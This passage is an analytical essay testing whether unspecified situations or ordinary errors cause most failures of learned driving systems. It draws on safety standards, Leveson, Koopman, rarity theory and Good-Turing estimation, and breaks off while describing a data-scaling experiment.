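# Do unspecified situations cause most failures of learned driving systems?

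## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A learned driving system is driving software whose perception, predictions or driving decisions come largely from training on data. Older software relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Robotaxis run on learned systems, and so do many private cars whose drivers still have to watch the road. The engineering society SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. From level 3 upwards it counts as an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving within set limits and without human supervision. (Level 5, the top of the scale, has no limits.)

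When one of these vehicles crashes or does something dangerous, people often explain that it met a situation nobody had prepared it for. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, spreads to more US cities, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have "no script to handle". Safety engineers have long held a similar view of software, that it causes accidents mostly because its requirements left something out, and much less often because programmers coded the requirements wrongly.

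If unspecified situations cause most failures of learned driving systems, the remedy is fuller requirements and wider training data. But a longer list of odd situations will not help much if the vehicles fail mostly in scenes they have encountered many thousands of times.

### How the software works

The traditional design is a pipeline. A perception module identifies what is around the vehicle, such as lanes, signals, cars and people. A prediction module estimates what the other road users will do over the next few seconds. A planning module then picks a path and a speed, and a control module turns these into steering and braking. Engineers can develop each module separately, but according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), errors accumulate from one module to the next. If the perception module labels a cyclist as a signpost, the prediction module will predict that it stays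 still, and the planning module will pick a path that doesn't allow for the cyclist moving.

Mistakes are usually named after the pipeline stage where they occur. In a perception error, the system misjudges what is there. In a prediction error, it misjudges what those things will do next, and in a planning error, it misjudges what the vehicle should do. These names identify the stage but not the cause. Overlooking a pedestrian is a perception error whether it happens in a blizzard, which the car's training never included, or on a dry street at noon.

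In an end-to-end design, one network turns raw sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands. Engineers train it to imitate recorded driving or reward it for driving well, often in simulation. This avoids hand-designed interfaces between modules, but the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early end-to-end networks as opaque and sensitive to any shift between the training data and the road. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His claim deserves somewhat less weight because he was talking about competitors' designs.

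Most real systems fall between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) for strange scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what others will do and proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Engineers can train the whole chain together and still inspect the objects it has identified. Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in much the same terms, as Understanding AI noted in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Investigators can use the identified objects to check whether a car detected a pedestrian, a question that may have no clear answer in a pure end-to-end network.

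### What counts as the specification

The specification is everything that defines what the system must do. For a learned driving system, this means the written requirements, traffic law, the operational design domain and, in effect, the training data.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a human pilot decides whether the weather is fit for flying, whereas a driverless car must itself detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely. So a situation outside the ODD can still fall within the specification. For example, if the ODD excludes flooded roads, the specification at least requires the car to stay out of them.

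Training data belong on the list because nobody writes down most of what a learned system does. The requirements don't need to mention a ball that rolls out between parked cars if thousands of recorded drivers slowed down for one. The data also change with experience. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving in its records, then generates better behaviour for those moments and trains on it. A situation missing from the specification in March may be in it by June, so any judgement about whether a crash involved an unspecified situation should give the date of the specification it relies on.

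ISO 21448, a standard from the international standards body ISO (2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. It distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification is an omission, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included and the system therefore cannot process. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. In ISO's example of a performance insufficiency being triggered, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. Engineers may know of either kind in advance or learn of it only later. In both cases some feature of the scene has to trigger the dangerous behaviour, so finding an odd trigger does not by itself show that the specification had a gap.

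### Leveson's finding and the problem of hindsight

The best-known advocate of the engineering claim is Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined five accidents of the late 1990s and concluded that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, have involved flawed requirements or a misunderstanding of what the software should do. The software behaved as its designers intended, but that behavior was unsafe.

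Mars Polar Lander is the clearest of her cases, and it shows that a situation can be missing from the requirements even when some people on the project understand it. The sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not describe it, and the software's designers made no allowance for it. The software most probably treated the false signal as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above Mars, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

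Leveson also cited a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and those the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* includes "unhandled" states and environmental conditions among the usual causes, which is very close to what people now say about robotaxis.

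Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, thought that investigators reached this diagnosis too easily. After an accident, anyone can write the requirement that would have prevented it. Investigators can then blame the requirements, on the grounds that engineers would have fixed the problem had they known about it. Almost any failure can be classified as a requirements failure by this reasoning.

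Johnson and Holloway used two sets of figures to show how much depends on who sorts the cases. One researcher, Vinter, attributed 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports to requirements, while another, Beizer, attributed 8% of more than 16,000. Johnson and Holloway doubted that the teams on Beizer's US government projects were three times better at writing requirements. They thought the shares differed because Vinter sorted his reports into nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen narrow ones. They also traced the claim that requirements errors cause over 90% of safety-critical failures to an author who himself called the underlying study "folklore".

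Johnson and Holloway's main example is an aircraft engine that shut down in flight. Its electronic controller had two redundant channels, and both had failed. In one channel, corrupted bits turned up in unused memory. An investigator could blame a requirement that overlooked such corruption, the detailed design, or the testing. In the other channel, solder joints had cracked. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so both were vulnerable to the same heat stress. Fixing the "missing requirement" alone would have left that weakness in place. Johnson and Holloway objected to using requirements as a catch-all explanation, though they did not deny that requirements matter.

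A later NASA survey shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Extra code could have averted 40% of them, "albeit in hindsight", but only 16% involved something the project could not reasonably have known beforehand. Mars Polar Lander is in the first group but not the second. Even the larger share is not a majority, but Prokop deliberately left root causes aside, so her count does not refute Leveson's. The two also give different, though accurate, descriptions of the loss of the rocket Ariane 5, which exploded on its first flight after a number grew too large for its storage space. Leveson stresses that the requirements omitted the new rocket's trajectory, while Prokop classifies the loss as a programming error with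 no missing code.

### From spacecraft to driving

One step in Leveson's argument does not apply to learned systems. The software she describes reliably did what it was designed to do, so a bad outcome suggested a flaw in the design. A trained model is not guaranteed to do what it was designed to do. Suppose a model recognises 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians in new pictures of the same streets it was trained on. It misses the remaining one even though the requirements omit nothing and the training data contain many pedestrians.

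Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate this distinction with two pedestrians. The model detects the first in one video frame but misses him in the next, so it fails even though it is able to recognise him. The second wears a type of clothing that was absent from the training data, so the model has had no chance to learn it. They also distinguish what is unknown to the engineers from what is unknown to the model. Snow, for example, is familiar to engineers but unknown to a car they trained only in a warm region.

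A testable version of the claim is that more than half of learned driving systems' failures happen in unspecified situations, meaning situations that neither the requirements nor the training data covered before the failure. The main rival explanation is ordinary error, a mistake in a kind of scene that the requirements cover and that has many examples in the training data.

"Failures" still needs pinning down, because three different shares go by that name. Take an invented fleet with 100 crashes. Other road users cause 80 of them, often by running into a stopped robotaxi. The driving system's own behaviour contributes to the remaining 20, and 8 of these happen in unspecified situations. Those 20 crashes badly injure four people, three of them in unspecified situations. The results look like this:

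| Question | Share due to unspecified situations |
|---|---|
| Of all crashes | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Of contributing failures | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Of severe injuries in contributing failures | 3 of 4 (75%) |

For this fleet, the claim that unspecified situations cause most of the trouble is false on the first two measures and true on the third. The middle row counts contributing failures, which are crashes or dangerous acts to which the driving system's own behaviour contributed. These include acts that hurt no one, such as a robotaxi running a red light into an empty junction. The middle share is the fairest test of the engineering claim, because the first includes many mistakes by other people. The third matters most to anyone on the street, but severe injuries are so few that one more or less can change the result.

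The available statistics do not match these questions well. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, regardless of fault, under its Standing General Order (SGO). Some studies compare a fleet's crash rate with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers in the same area, adjusted to make the comparison fair. A fleet's crash rate can be well below its benchmark whether unspecified situations cause all of its crashes or none of them.

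### When every mistake is an edge case

In everyday use, an edge case is a rare or unusual situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman prefers to use the term for anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, an ordinary sight, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

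Koopman explains the idea with clusters of data points. Suppose the training data form one cluster for dry days and another for wet days. A new example inside either cluster is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and a frozen road lies far from both. Both are out-of-distribution, and the model may handle them badly. Ordinary things can also combine in ways that the training data missed. A car at a stop sign on a fixed post stops and then goes on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman adds that such cases have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk.

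He goes further and argues that, unless its equipment is defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake has "by definition encountered an edge case", because it must have been under-trained on something.

Koopman puts the claim so strongly because he wants to end a quarrel between companies and their critics. Companies use "edge case" as an excuse, as if rarity made an incident unimportant, and critics answer that the same thing happened to them last week. He argues that the vehicle's behaviour depends on what its training contained, not on how common people think a situation is. He considers whether the company should have dealt with the problem earlier a legitimate but separate question. He expects objections, and suspects that they are really about whether anyone can improve the training. His view gives engineers a sound working rule, which is to treat every mistake as evidence of a gap in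 the training and look for that gap.

Koopman's definition is circular as an account of causes. The only evidence of under-training it requires is the mistake itself, so it would also cover Madala and Do's pedestrian, whom the model detected a frame earlier. Koopman acknowledges that retraining does not always work, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses. But if a company adds the missing examples and the mistake persists, the system still counts as under-trained under his definition, however many more examples the company adds. On these terms, no crash could be evidence for or against the claim. His picture of the clusters also rests on an openly stated presumption that the system will handle examples inside a cluster properly, which is what the evidence has to show.

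"Unspecified" can also be defined too narrowly. Traffic law requires every driver to take care and avoid collisions. If that general duty were enough to make a situation specified, no situation would be unspecified, and the claim that unspecified situations cause most failures would be false by definition.

### Sorting a single crash

A usable test has to look at what existed before the event: a specific rule of the road, the published ODD, the company's own requirements, earlier incidents of the same kind, and whatever anyone can establish about the training data. The crash cannot serve as its own proof of a gap. Nor can a familiar-looking street serve as proof that there was none. Five findings are then possible:

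- Unspecified situation: neither the requirements nor the training data covered it beforehand.
- Missing response rule: the system detected the situation but had no adequate rule for what to do. This is a partial gap in the specification.
- Ordinary error: the requirements covered this kind of scene, the training data held plenty of it, and the system got it wrong.
- Another party's error: someone else caused the crash and the driving system's behaviour did not contribute.
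- Undetermined: the evidence does not allow a choice.

A missing response rule does not necessarily lead to a bad outcome. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who advise or direct a driverless vehicle when it requests help. Koopman's concern is that the vehicle may not request help when it needs it, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it has not learned.

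Some cases don't fit neatly into any one finding. For example, a specific law may cover a scene that appears only a few times in the training data. This is an edge case in Koopman's sense, but it is not an unspecified situation, because someone had already written down what the car must do. It is not quite an ordinary error either. Outsiders can rarely see a company's training data, so many such cases will remain undetermined.

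The word "situation" poses a harder problem, because whether a crash counts as unspecified depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose a robotaxi turns right on a wet evening and hits a woman on a marked crossing. She is pushing a shoulder-high laundry cart and holding a clear umbrella, and a shop sign casts pink light across the road. Described as "a pedestrian on a marked crossing", the crash is an ordinary error, since the law requires the car to yield and any city driving dataset contains many such crossings. If the description is "a person half hidden behind a tall cart, at night, in rain", it is less clear whether the situation was specified. Once the umbrella and the pink light are included, no requirement mentions the scene and no training example matches it, so the same crash counts as an unspecified situation. With enough detail every crash is unique, which leads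 back to Koopman's definition.

A detail belongs in the description only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it changes what the car ought to do, as the construction worker's hand on the stop sign does. The laundry cart doesn't meet this condition, since the car must yield with or without it. The second is that evidence from outside the crash shows that the detail makes the system perform worse. The yellow clothing in Koopman's example would qualify, and so would the cart if tests showed that the same software failed to detect people behind carts. Until someone runs those tests, the description leaves out the cart, and the robotaxi's mistake counts as an ordinary error.

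## The argument from rare events

The theoretical case for the claim starts with how engineers prepare cars for the road: they drive many miles, on streets and in simulation, and fix whatever goes wrong. But if there are enough kinds of unexpected situations, and each kind is rare enough, no practical amount of driving will reveal more than a small fraction of them.

### A billion test miles

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, quantifies this argument. If critical mishaps happen once per 100 million miles, testers have to drive three to ten times as far to confirm that rate, so Koopman plans for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He also assumes that the car, before any fixes, encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

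That rate could come from 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once per 100 million miles. The testers would then meet every kind about ten times, and with luck they would fix them all. The same rate could also come from 100,000 kinds, each turning up once per 100 billion miles. The testers would again meet about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and 99% of the kinds would never appear. Fixing every surprise they saw would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

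Koopman named this problem the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. He says the car also needs a way to recognize when it has met an unexpected situation.

Simulation is of limited help because it can miss rare events that are absent from the data used to build it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles using 100 million miles of recorded road data. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. There may be many such events, and together they can happen often enough to make the company miss a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner think it might cost too much to find enough of them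 before launch, so they propose launching carefully and watching near misses closely.

The arithmetic is right, but its conclusion depends on the number of kinds of surprise, which Koopman made up for the example. He was open about this, and his slide showing the tail is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The example shows that surprises could be very hard to get rid of, but it can't show that they outnumber mistakes in familiar scenes, because it includes no such mistakes.

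By 2026 Koopman had become more confident. He wrote that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch, and he took their use of remote assistants as an admission of this. The use of remote assistants is fair evidence that the cars still encounter situations they can't handle alone, but weaker evidence about what causes crashes, since a car that stops and asks for help has usually avoided one.

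Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a tail directly in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They found that a curve with only one or two parameters fits the variability of both human and automated driving, including the extremes. But the curve describes how far behaviour strays from the usual, and Koopman's argument requires a count of the different kinds of surprise.

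### Why models learn little from rare events

A model may learn little from a rare event even when the training data includes it. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) formulates this problem mathematically.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's parameters, and averages the results to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. If only one example in a million is useful for learning to avoid crashes, almost every batch will contain none, and the other examples will add noise.

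Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that ignores everything except the safety-critical examples. Let *p* be the fraction of examples that are safety-critical. They prove that, under two assumptions,

variance using all examples ≥ (1/*p*) × variance using only the critical ones.

If *p* is one in a million, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance. (Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in *p*.)

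Their first assumption is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The second is that the typical size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. They say they chose both to keep the theory simple, and that the second holds best at the start of training. The first assumption suits their main illustration, in which a model learns to steer simulated traffic to provoke crashes, because the model can learn little from uneventful driving. It suits pedestrian detection much less well, because a detector can learn a lot about what people look like from footage in which nothing happens.

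Still, Liu and Feng report that existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to 1.

The curse of rarity gives less support than its name suggests to the claim that unspecified situations cause most failures. Liu and Feng's examples of a safety-critical event include misidentifying an unknown object, which may well be an unspecified situation. But they also include misjudging where a nearby pedestrian will walk, which can happen on any street and would usually be an ordinary error. Liu and Feng write that the shape of the distribution is "not essential", while Koopman's argument depends on it. They explain why rare mistakes are hard to train away, whether or not the scene was unusual.

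They add that the problem gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer events to learn from. This must apply to common kinds of error too. Once a model misses only one pedestrian in ten million, its misses on ordinary streets are about as rare as any unusual event.

Later papers mostly accept the diagnosis and propose ways to address the problem. Liu's own group trained virtual vehicles on the rare events in traffic data, and the University of Michigan (2023) reported that these vehicles could make testing thousands of times faster. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from a collision and works backwards to physically possible movements that lead to it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates when a situation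 is beyond its abilities, requests guidance and learns from those situations. They report fewer safety violations in new and dangerous scenarios.

If such methods work, training can include many examples of an event that is rare on the road. They should work best on dangerous arrangements of things that engineers already know how to simulate, such as a car cutting in. In his 2018 slides, Koopman objected that simulation only tests "things you have thought of".

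### Adding in the familiar failures

The rival calculation counts every failure, including those in scenes the car meets all day. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write a car's overall probability of failure as a sum over kinds of scenario. For each kind, they multiply how often it comes up by how often the car fails in it. If one separates the unseen situations from the rest and counts per mile, the sum becomes:

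failure rate = Σ (familiar encounters per mile × failures per encounter) + (surprises per mile × failures per surprise)

Take a familiar encounter that happens once a mile, such as passing a pedestrian near the kerb, and suppose the car gets it wrong once in ten million times. That makes 10 failures per 100 million miles. Now suppose that the car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles and fails in one of every hundred. That is also 10 failures per 100 million miles, so the two sources of risk are equal. Small changes to the inputs upset this balance:

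| Change to the example | Familiar failures per 100M miles | Failures in surprises per 100M miles | Share from surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Car fails familiar encounters 10 times as often | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Car fails familiar encounters a tenth as often | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Ten such familiar encounters per mile | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Surprises a tenth as frequent | 10 | 1 | 9% |
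| Car fails in 1 of every 10 surprises | 10 | 100 | 91% |

In the original example, familiar encounters are 100,000 times as common as surprises, so surprises cause most failures only if the car is more than 100,000 times as likely to fail in one. A car that was 1,000 times as likely to fail in a surprise as in a familiar encounter would still have 99% of its failures in familiar encounters. Showing that a model does very badly in surprises is therefore not enough to show that they cause most of its failures.

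The same caution applies to counting kinds of fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Sixty such bugs together would cause a failure about every 83 years, while a single bug that causes a failure every five years would cause nearly 17 times as many. Rare faults can make up most of the faults in a system and still cause few of its failures, unless there are enormous numbers of them, as in Koopman's second example.

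Zhao and colleagues also point out that one fault can affect many scenarios. A car that misjudges distances when the sun is low might clip a traffic cone in one city, brake late for a cyclist in another and hit a parked lorry in a third. An engineer who sorts these failures by cause rather than by scene will see that three apparent surprises come from a single weakness, which recurs every sunny evening.

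Differences in severity can have the opposite effect. If, in the original example, one in five failures in surprise situations injures somebody, compared with one in twenty failures in familiar ones, surprises cause half the failures but 80% of the injuries. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) similarly asserts that rare scenarios are "disproportionately responsible for severe failures". Its examples are failing to detect jaywalking pedestrians and misreading an articulated bus. Neither jaywalkers nor articulated buses are unusual in a large city, so it isn't clear that these failures count as surprises.

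### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

There is a standard way to estimate how often something new will happen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn. Someone draws coloured balls from it, puts each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a colour not yet drawn.

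The Good-Turing estimate is the number of colours that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of draws. For failures it becomes:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

Say a company has logged 200 contributing failures and sorted them into 70 kinds, 30 of which have happened only once. The estimated chance that the next contributing failure will be of a new kind is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. This works because any of the 200 failures could have come last. It would then have been new only if no other failure in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200.

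The estimate requires a fair number of failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at a little over 0.6 divided by the number of observations. With 200 failures, the typical error is at most about 5.5 percentage points. With 20, it can exceed 17 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

A company could use a log like this to distinguish Koopman's two examples. Both test drives would produce about 1,000 surprises. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear just once, so the estimate would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear just once, and the estimate would be 99%. A company with good enough records could therefore, in principle, replace the question mark on his slide with a number.

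But the method assumes that failures are independent and that the mix of kinds stays the same. Neither is true of driving, because a power cut can trap dozens of cars in the same way on the same night, and a move to a new city changes the mix. Also, if engineers fix each kind of failure as soon as it appears, every kind in the log will have happened only once, and the estimate will be 100% even if hardly any kinds remain. To avoid this, the company would have to count failures over a period when it didn't change the software.

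The result also depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the Good-Turing idea from situations that a dataset lacks to situations with too few examples, and tried it on data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of situations with too few examples rose with each refinement. With even finer categories, about 95% of the situations a device would meet in use had fewer than five examples.

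Pal and colleagues got the same 95% from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the match as a sign that the method is general. The match could equally come from dividing small samples into very small categories. Driving failures present the same problem, as with the laundry cart and the umbrella, so analysts have to set their categories before they look at the failures.

Even then, a new kind of failure is not the same as an unspecified situation. The company's 30 one-off failures might include a botched left turn at an ordinary junction. An unspecified situation may also cause several failures before anyone fixes it.

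A related method, from *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), treats categories like coupons in a collection and calculates how many scenarios a dataset must hold before it has probably captured every category above a given frequency. A dataset needs about 3 million scenarios to have a 95% chance of including a single category that makes up one in a million scenarios. This limits how common any one missing category can be, but not how common all the missing categories are together, and their combined frequency causes the harm in Koopman's second example.

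### Do ordinary errors get trained away?

Many people would accept all this and still expect a mature system to fail mostly in situations it has never encountered, because companies see ordinary errors constantly and remove them through training. Hu and colleagues describe current technology as reliable in familiar conditions and prone to abrupt failure in rare ones.

The theory of ordinary software offers some support, since it implies that testing removes frequent faults and leaves rare ones. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, consider a program whose engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ goes unnoticed for a time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). After a billion miles, a fault that shows up every 10 million miles has almost certainly been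 fixed, while one that shows up every 10 billion miles has a 90% chance of remaining.

It is even possible to say how bad the remainder can be. On average, a fault contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the failure rate after testing. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains, this is largest when λ = 1/*t*, that is, when the fault shows up about once in the whole test. If there are *N* faults, the expected failure rate can't exceed *N*/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. For 100 faults and a billion miles, the limit is one failure per 27 million miles. For 100,000 faults it is one per 27,000 miles. (Koopman's second example does much better than this limit, because each of his surprises is too rare to do the most damage.)

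Bishop and Bloomfield also found that the failure rates of faults roughly follow a log-normal curve. For the operating systems they list, a fault one standard deviation above the middle of the curve typically causes failures hundreds of times as often as one that is one standard deviation below it. Because the rates vary so widely, engineers remove the worst faults early and then make slower and slower progress.

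However, a rare fault can occur in an ordinary scene, so the fact that rare faults remain doesn't show that surprises remain. For example, a car may make an ordinary error, such as misjudging a cyclist on a clear afternoon, only once in a billion miles because the error depends on a chance combination of angle and timing.

Learned systems also fit the assumptions badly. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that engineers correct each fault immediately, that a correction doesn't affect the other faults, and that the inputs don't change. A learned system's ordinary errors are often a remaining error rate, which more training may lower without bringing it to zero, rather than separate faults that somebody can delete. Retraining changes the whole network, so it can also damage skills that the car already had. Hu and colleagues considered this danger serious enough to build a constraint against it into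 their method. The inputs also change as a fleet spreads to new cities.

The share of failures caused by surprises therefore depends on which kind of failure falls faster. If there are again 10 familiar failures and 10 failures in surprises at the start, and training cuts the familiar ones to 1 but the others only to 5, surprises will cause 83% of the remaining failures, as expected from the maturity argument. But a company might instead make its cars slow down and call for help whenever they are unsure. That could cut failures in surprises to 1 but familiar failures only to 5, because a car that is confidently wrong about an ordinary pedestrian would not call for help. Surprises would then cause 17% of the remaining failures.

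Some unspecified situations also become familiar as a system matures. Once a company has trained its cars on flooded streets, for example, any mistakes the cars still make there no longer count as failures in unspecified situations.

### The rates that would decide it

The theory is compatible with surprises causing 9% of failures or 91%, and safety standards don't settle the figure. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous, and it requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably small. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability, but suggests 16 methods for estimating the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) lists what a developer would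 need to know, including how often known hazardous scenarios occur and whether the conditions that trigger a failure are more likely in some scenarios than in others.

Failures in familiar situations are easier to measure than failures in unspecified ones. Fleet logs show how often cars pass pedestrians or turn across traffic, and engineers can test a model on many such scenes, though measuring error rates near one in ten million takes very large tests. Nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of, but subtraction can still give an upper limit on the failures such situations cause. If a fleet has 20 contributing failures per 100 million miles and familiar errors explain 15 of them, unspecified situations explain at most 5. This calculation needs a reliable total and an honest count of the familiar errors, and companies own most of the data for both.

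## Tests of driving models on common and unusual scenes

The share of a driving model's failures that happen in unusual scenes depends partly on how much worse the model does in them than in familiar ones. Researchers can measure this difference by deciding which scenes count as unusual and then testing the same model on both kinds.

### Defining unusual scenes by the training data

Engineers often define corner cases (another name for edge cases) by listing examples, such as an animal on the road or thick fog. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, compare each scene with the training data instead. If *x* is what the sensors record and *y* is the correct description of it, the scene is a corner case when

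*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

where *P* is the distribution of the training data. The same scene can therefore be a corner case for one model and routine for another. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier list includes traffic jams as anomalies, although the level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams.

Their definition depends only on the training data, so the written requirements may still cover a corner case. But it avoids the circularity of Koopman's definition, because anyone with the training data can apply it before the model makes a mistake and then see whether the model fails.

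Another definition, cited in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), also counts new things that may not be rare, such as e-scooters when they first appeared. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues) counts an unusual movement only if it is also relevant to the car. For example, a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes would not count for a car that is still far away.

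Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of corner case. In a semantic one, an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar image. In a co-variate one, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, for example because of fog. A child who runs out from behind a parked car may be neither, since the training data may contain plenty of children and parked cars. That scene is dangerous because the moving car's sensors can't detect the child until late, and the remedy is to drive slowly near parked cars.

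The test used two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, that label every pixel of a street picture. Their training pictures came from Cityscapes, a collection with no bad weather. The method averages the activity in a network's encoder for each training picture and fits a statistical distribution to these averages. It flags a new picture as a co-variate corner case if the distribution is close to zero at that picture's average.

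The method's score is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 99.9% on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night, and 99.8% on pictures of Indian streets. With artificial fog, it scored 68% when the fog was light and 98.5% when it was heavy. The light fog also reduced the networks' performance less.

A simpler method, averaging each network's uncertainty over all the pixels, did worse than guessing on the real bad-weather pictures (30% and 45%) because the networks tended to be less uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures. This fits Koopman's concern about overconfidence, though Schmidt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the averaging, which hides where in the picture the uncertainty lies.

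They also added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a set of pictures of obstacles on the road, and had both networks pick out the obstacles. Precision here is a score out of 100 for separating obstacles from everything else. The false alarm rate is the share of non-obstacle pixels that a network wrongly flags as obstacles when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

| Fog | U3HS precision | U3HS false alarms | Prior2Former precision | Prior2Former false alarms |
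|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1% | 66.6 | 16.8% |
| Light | 51.7 | 45.4% | 67.6 | 16.0% |
| Medium | 49.6 | 43.8% | 68.2 | 15.3% |
| Heavy | 50.1 | 40.8% | 69.6 | 17.6% |

Fog raised U3HS's false alarms by more than half but barely changed Prior2Former's, although neither network had trained on fog. So an out-of-distribution scene doesn't always cause a failure. Error rates were also high without fog, but those scenes weren't fully familiar either, because the obstacles were unfamiliar objects.

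### Driving with and without the right training

Another approach is to keep the test the same and change the training. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports results for two versions of its planning model in Town13, a town in the driving simulator CARLA. The version that had never trained on Town13 got a driving score of 13.4, more than 50% lower than the version whose training data included examples from the town. Both versions faced the same roads and traffic tasks, so unfamiliarity probably explains most of the difference.

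In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with much more data. They trained a model to plan a path six seconds ahead from camera and lidar data, using up to 4 million recorded examples of real driving sorted into 23 types of scene. In one experiment, they left two types out of the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting in a queue to turn.

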